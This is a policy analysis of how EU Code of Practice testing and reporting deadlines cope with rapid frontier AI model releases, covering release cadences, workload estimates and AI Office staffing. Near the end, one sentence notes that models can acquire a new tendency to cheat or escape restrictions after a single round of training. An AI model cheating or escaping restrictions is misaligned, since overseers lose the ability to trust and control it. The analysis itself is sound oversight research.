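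Even clearly worded rules need revision. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review and update the text on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. The reviews would involve independent experts but could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. The chairs also wanted continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews and, only in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately.

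On a two-year schedule, the first revision would fall around July 2027. That would be a convenient time to end the special rule for old reference models, just before the August deadline for those still on sale. The same revision could add a public notice for similarly safe models and limit the grace period to one use per model.

The AI Office may lack the staff to do all this. The chairs recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit, which had 36 shortly before enforcement began. They also warned that urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office assigned to follow frontier AI developments and consider what they meant for its work, and proposed a separate foresight unit. Without one, the AI Office may be slow to notice that a benchmark has become too easy or that an old reference model is no longer a sensible standard.

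## How the rules fit rapid model releases

Leading developers now release models every few weeks, while the Code suggests about four weeks of testing per model. A large company can keep up by testing several models at once and reusing earlier work. Keeping up is harder for the AI Office, which has few staff and may get most of the evidence only after a model is on the market.

### How often developers release models

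These are some of the main releases of 2025 and 2026:

| Releases | Dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 22 May, 5 August, 29 September, 15 October and 24 November 2025 | 75, 55, 16, 40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 7 August, 12 November and 11 December 2025 | 97, 29 |
| Four of Google's Gemini Flash models | 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026 | 63, 23, 20 |
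| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon | 13 October, 28 October and 18 November 2026 | 15, 21 |

Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted four releases of Flash, Google's line of small, fast models, between May and early September. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, covered the second on 21 July. The third came about three weeks later (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026), and the fourth followed 20 days after that.

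The larger Gemini 4 models followed at a similar pace. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The other three seem to be Argon, Carbon and the smaller Hydrogen. The seven weeks apparently start on 30 September, when Google first posted about Argon. But The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) dates Argon's launch to 13 October, which would put all four releases within 36 days.

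OpenAI and Anthropic were also releasing models quickly. OpenAI issued its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and by 17 November it had released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 18 November, the three highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's main index were Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon, all released within about ten days.

### New models, further training and smaller siblings

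These counts do not show how many Model Reports were due, because whether a release is legally a new model depends on its pre-training run. Developers seldom disclose enough to settle the question, but some cases are fairly clear:

| Release | What it probably is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro upgrade, June 2025 | A further-trained version | Google said it built on the version released in May |
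| Gemini 3.8 Flash | A further-trained version | It came 20 days after 3.7, and Google said AI agents had helped refine the underlying models |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Two versions of one model | Anthropic said they share an underlying model |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | A smaller sibling | Google sells it for speed and efficiency, and it scores well below Carbon and Neon |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Unclear | It is cheaper and faster than Carbon but scores slightly higher |

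Version numbers are a poor guide. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series. Output speed is also inconclusive. Neon produces about 110 tokens a second and Carbon about 57, which suggests that Neon is smaller, but better hardware or software could also explain the difference.

Hydrogen looks like a good candidate for similarly safe status. In a Google table that Willison reproduced, it scores 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Carbon. Neon is a harder case. It scores 61 on the same index and is a few points ahead of Carbon as a coding agent, so it might also score higher on a relevant hacking benchmark, which would normally rule out similarly safe status for cyber offence. But Google had promoted Carbon for its cybersecurity skills in particular in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), so Neon could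 be better at coding but worse at hacking, and a general index can't show whether it is.

### A year's work for one developer

Suppose a signatory makes nine releases in 2027: two new base models, three materially improved versions of them, and four smaller siblings. That is about one release every six weeks. The workload depends on several assumptions:

- Each small model has its own pre-training run and counts as a systemic-risk model, so it needs its own report.
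- Each improved version undermines the existing safety case, so the company must complete a full assessment and an update before releasing it. The improved versions also score too high to qualify as similarly safe.
- The company has identified only the four fixed risks, and it can find outside evaluators for all of them.
- The AI Office has each base model's report before the smaller siblings come out.
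- No incident or new jailbreak forces an extra update.
- No six-monthly update falls due, because the company updates its best models more often than that and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Without the similarly safe provision | Small models qualify for every risk | Small models qualify only for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessments | 9 | 9, of which 4 should be lighter | 9 |
| New Model Reports | 6 | 6 | 6 |
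| Report updates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Releases that need outside evaluation | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside evaluations, counting each risk separately | 36 | 20 | 32 |

The provision removes at most 16 of the 36 outside evaluations, or four if the small models have new tools and qualify only for biology. The company must still complete every report and full assessment. To use the provision, it must also carry out and justify up to 16 comparisons (four risks for each of four models).

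How the small models are classified matters more. If they count as versions of the base models, and the base models' reports already cover them, the company needs only two new reports, three updates and five full assessments. Even without using the provision, it needs only 20 outside evaluations. This gives a company a good reason to describe a small model as a version of a large one, so the AI Office would do well to ask about the small model's pre-training.

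The company could also save work by writing a more robust safety case. If it shows in January that the risks would stay acceptable even if the model were substantially better at coding, an improved version in April might not undermine that case. At best, none of the three improved versions needs an event-driven update, and the number of full assessments falls from nine to six, though a six-monthly update might then fall due. The company would have to test the January model more thoroughly and allow a wider safety margin, which seems a fair exchange.

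### Fitting four weeks of testing between releases

The Code suggests 20 business days for each round of testing, so nine rounds would take 180 of the about 260 business days in a year. One team could just about complete them one after another if the releases were evenly spaced.

They rarely are. If Google had spent exactly 20 business days testing each of its larger Gemini 4 models and finished the day before release, its schedule would have looked like this, ignoring public holidays:

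| Model | Tests start | Tests end | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 15 September | 12 October | 13 October |
| Carbon | 30 September | 27 October | 28 October |
| Neon | 21 October | 17 November | 18 November |

Google would have begun testing Carbon nearly two weeks before it launched Argon, and begun testing Neon a week before anyone outside the company had access to Carbon. A company with enough staff and computing power can run tests in parallel like this. But it learns less from one model before it starts testing the next, and a bad result for one may take people away from testing another.

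The 20 days are only an example. Samwald and colleagues say the time needed depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is, so a company that repeats familiar tests can argue that it needs less time. If nine of the 20 days are spent designing and debugging the tests, a company that reuses them on a further-trained version needs about 11 days, which would fit into the 14 business days between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

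The company may also be able to use the same literature review, and the same data on what people can do without AI, for several models. But its old test scores may be out of date, because further training can change the abilities they measured. Even if the training was meant to improve only coding, the company should at least rerun its automated tests for the other risks.

Outside evaluations are harder to speed up. A company that releases models every three weeks cannot search for evaluators before each release. It needs standing agreements that give evaluators access to models during development.

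The delay allowed for Model Reports causes another problem when releases come this quickly. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. If one of them was in the EU and Carbon was a new model, its report was due on 28 October. The full 15-business-day delay would have moved that deadline to 18 November, the day Google released Neon. On a strict reading, Google could not have used Carbon as a reference for Neon until then.

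### Late safety documents in 2025

For two releases in early 2025, developers published safety documents only after launch. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Campos criticised this delay and the one for Gemini 2.5.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but the card did not mention outside testing. Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but gave no details about them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also not said whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given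 earlier Gemini models to the British one.

The Code's deadlines did not yet apply to either release. If they had, a company that had already supplied a model to users in the EU could not have avoided them by calling the model experimental. Even with the longest permitted delay, the full report on a model released on 25 March 2025 would have been due on 15 April, a day before Google published its model card.

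Google documented Gemini 4 Argon more quickly. Dragan and Popa published their account of its safety work on launch day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages and covers all four of the Code's fixed risks. It has separate sections on outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. This is a large improvement on a short card published three weeks late, though Argon was a flagship, and companies have always documented their flagships most fully.

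Google documents smaller releases in less detail. In its 2025 model card, it promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with model cards for individual models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under its full safety reports. That report, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), was eight months old, and Google had since released newer Flash models.

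None of this proves that a company broke the Code. A company can send its Model Report to the AI Office on time without publishing anything, so only the AI Office can check whether the report was late.

### Whether signatories have used the provision

No signatory appears to have claimed publicly that one of its models is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, though companies have had many opportunities to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. A claim could still have gone unnoticed in a long system card, especially if the company used different words for it.

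The phrase does appear in documents by outsiders, such as METR's template. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exemption from outside testing as covering models "already proven comparably safe". That wording overstates the requirement, because nobody outside the company has to confirm the comparison before release.

The lack of public claims is weak evidence that companies are not using the provision, because they can make the claim in a confidential Model Report. But some may have decided that it saves too little work to be worthwhile. In the one-year example, a company whose small models have new tools would justify four comparisons to avoid four outside evaluations. The AI Office could publish the number of claims it receives without naming any company, which would at least show how often companies try to use the provision.

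### The complaint that reporting slows releases

Companies can make a good case that the rules require too much for minor releases. A small model that is weaker than its developer's flagship on every dangerous skill adds little risk, yet it still needs a full assessment and its own report. This work can also delay improvements that make a model safer. Axios quoted Google as saying that Gemini 3.7 Flash followed instructions "with greater fidelity" and asked for clarification when necessary, so each week of delay for paperwork would have kept customers on a model that was worse at both.

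Delaying a release is also expensive in a competitive market. According to Shao, Google's best model still ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's index when the company released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. Attackers could already use nine more capable models, so holding back another would have protected few people, at least from misuse that depends on general ability.

But Gemini 3.8 Flash also shows why a company should not assume that a release is minor. At high effort, it passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, a coding test, roughly the same as Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. It also used 30% more output tokens per task than the previous version, which came out 20 days earlier, and the Code lists more computing power at the time of use as an example of a change that can require an update. Google also released a separate cybersecurity version to governments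 and other approved users, which suggests it took the model's hacking abilities seriously.

The complaint is therefore convincing for small models that tests have shown to be weaker, but much less convincing for frequent upgrades. Most of the unnecessary work in the one-year example comes from the four full assessments of small models, which the Code does not expressly shorten. The AI Office could issue guidance on how much of the large model's assessment a company may reuse for the small models.

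### The complaint that releases outrun scrutiny

Critics of the current pace can point out that the AI Office may always be reading about a model its developer has already replaced. If Google had used the full delay for Carbon, the Office would have received the test results just as Neon came out. Outside researchers' findings could become public even later. If an evaluator had told Google about a flaw in Carbon on 28 October, a policy allowing the maximum normal delay of 30 business days could have kept the finding private until 9 December, three weeks after Neon's release.

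The gap may also grow as AI speeds up development. Google said long-running agents had "further accelerated" Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly evaluating and refining the models, Shao reported. Agents can also run automated safety tests faster, but they can do less to speed up a study in which volunteers spend weeks on laboratory tasks, or to reveal real-world misuse sooner.

**Whether the AI Office can keep up**

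The AI Office's safety unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, while the Code's chairs recommended 100. If four people need 20 business days to review one report or update properly, each review takes 80 working days of staff time. If each member of staff works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days a year, enough for 99 reviews if it does nothing else.

The chairs expected 5 to 15 developers to fall under the rules. If each sent nine reports and updates a year, like the company in the example, the AI Office would receive between 45 and 135:

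| Reports and updates a year | Working days needed | Share of time with 36 staff | Share of time with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3,600 | 45% | 16% |
| 135 | 10,800 | 136% | 49% |

Few developers release models this often, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for now. But the same unit also has to handle incident reports, write guidance, run its own tests and prepare enforcement cases, and not all its staff can judge a virology experiment. It will have to choose which reports to read closely, and short reports on similarly safe models are obvious candidates for skimming, even though outsiders may not have tested those models.

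Companies can reasonably reply that many small releases can be easier to follow than one large release each year, because the AI Office already understands most of each new model. The Code of Practice requires each report to explain how the model differs from the company's others on the market, and each update to list what has changed. A reviewer who has studied Carbon could start with those differences when Neon's report arrives.

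That works only if someone studied Carbon properly. It also works better for capabilities, which tend to rise gradually, than for a new tendency to cheat or escape restrictions, which can appear after a single round of training. The worry about scrutiny is therefore the more serious of the two complaints for flagships and major upgrades. The AI Office could refuse the 15-day delay to companies that plan another major release within the same three weeks, if it doubts that they are acting in good faith when they say they need the extra time.

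### Whether companies can slow down

Developers already delay releases when they have a reason to. Google expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but had not done so by 3 September. The Wall Street Journal, which Shao cites, reported that Google had discarded some candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. A company that can delay a release for months to improve the product can presumably wait a few weeks for a test result.

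Google also slowed a release for safety reasons. It limited Carbon to cybersecurity defenders on 28 October while it worked on the model's guardrails. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November. Google spent the 13 days in between collecting feedback from real users.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

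A leading company evidently considers a six-week delay acceptable, and that is longer than the 20 business days the Code suggests for evaluations. But Anthropic was in a good position to accept such a delay, because it had released the top-ranked model three weeks earlier and it continued its smaller-scale research. A company in tenth place might feel unable to do the same. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly mocked Google with the words "gemini who?" when it held that position in September.

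A delay by one company may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals. The AI Office could reduce this risk by enforcing a testing period for every signatory, although Meta and the Chinese developers that have not signed the Code could still try to show compliance with less testing.
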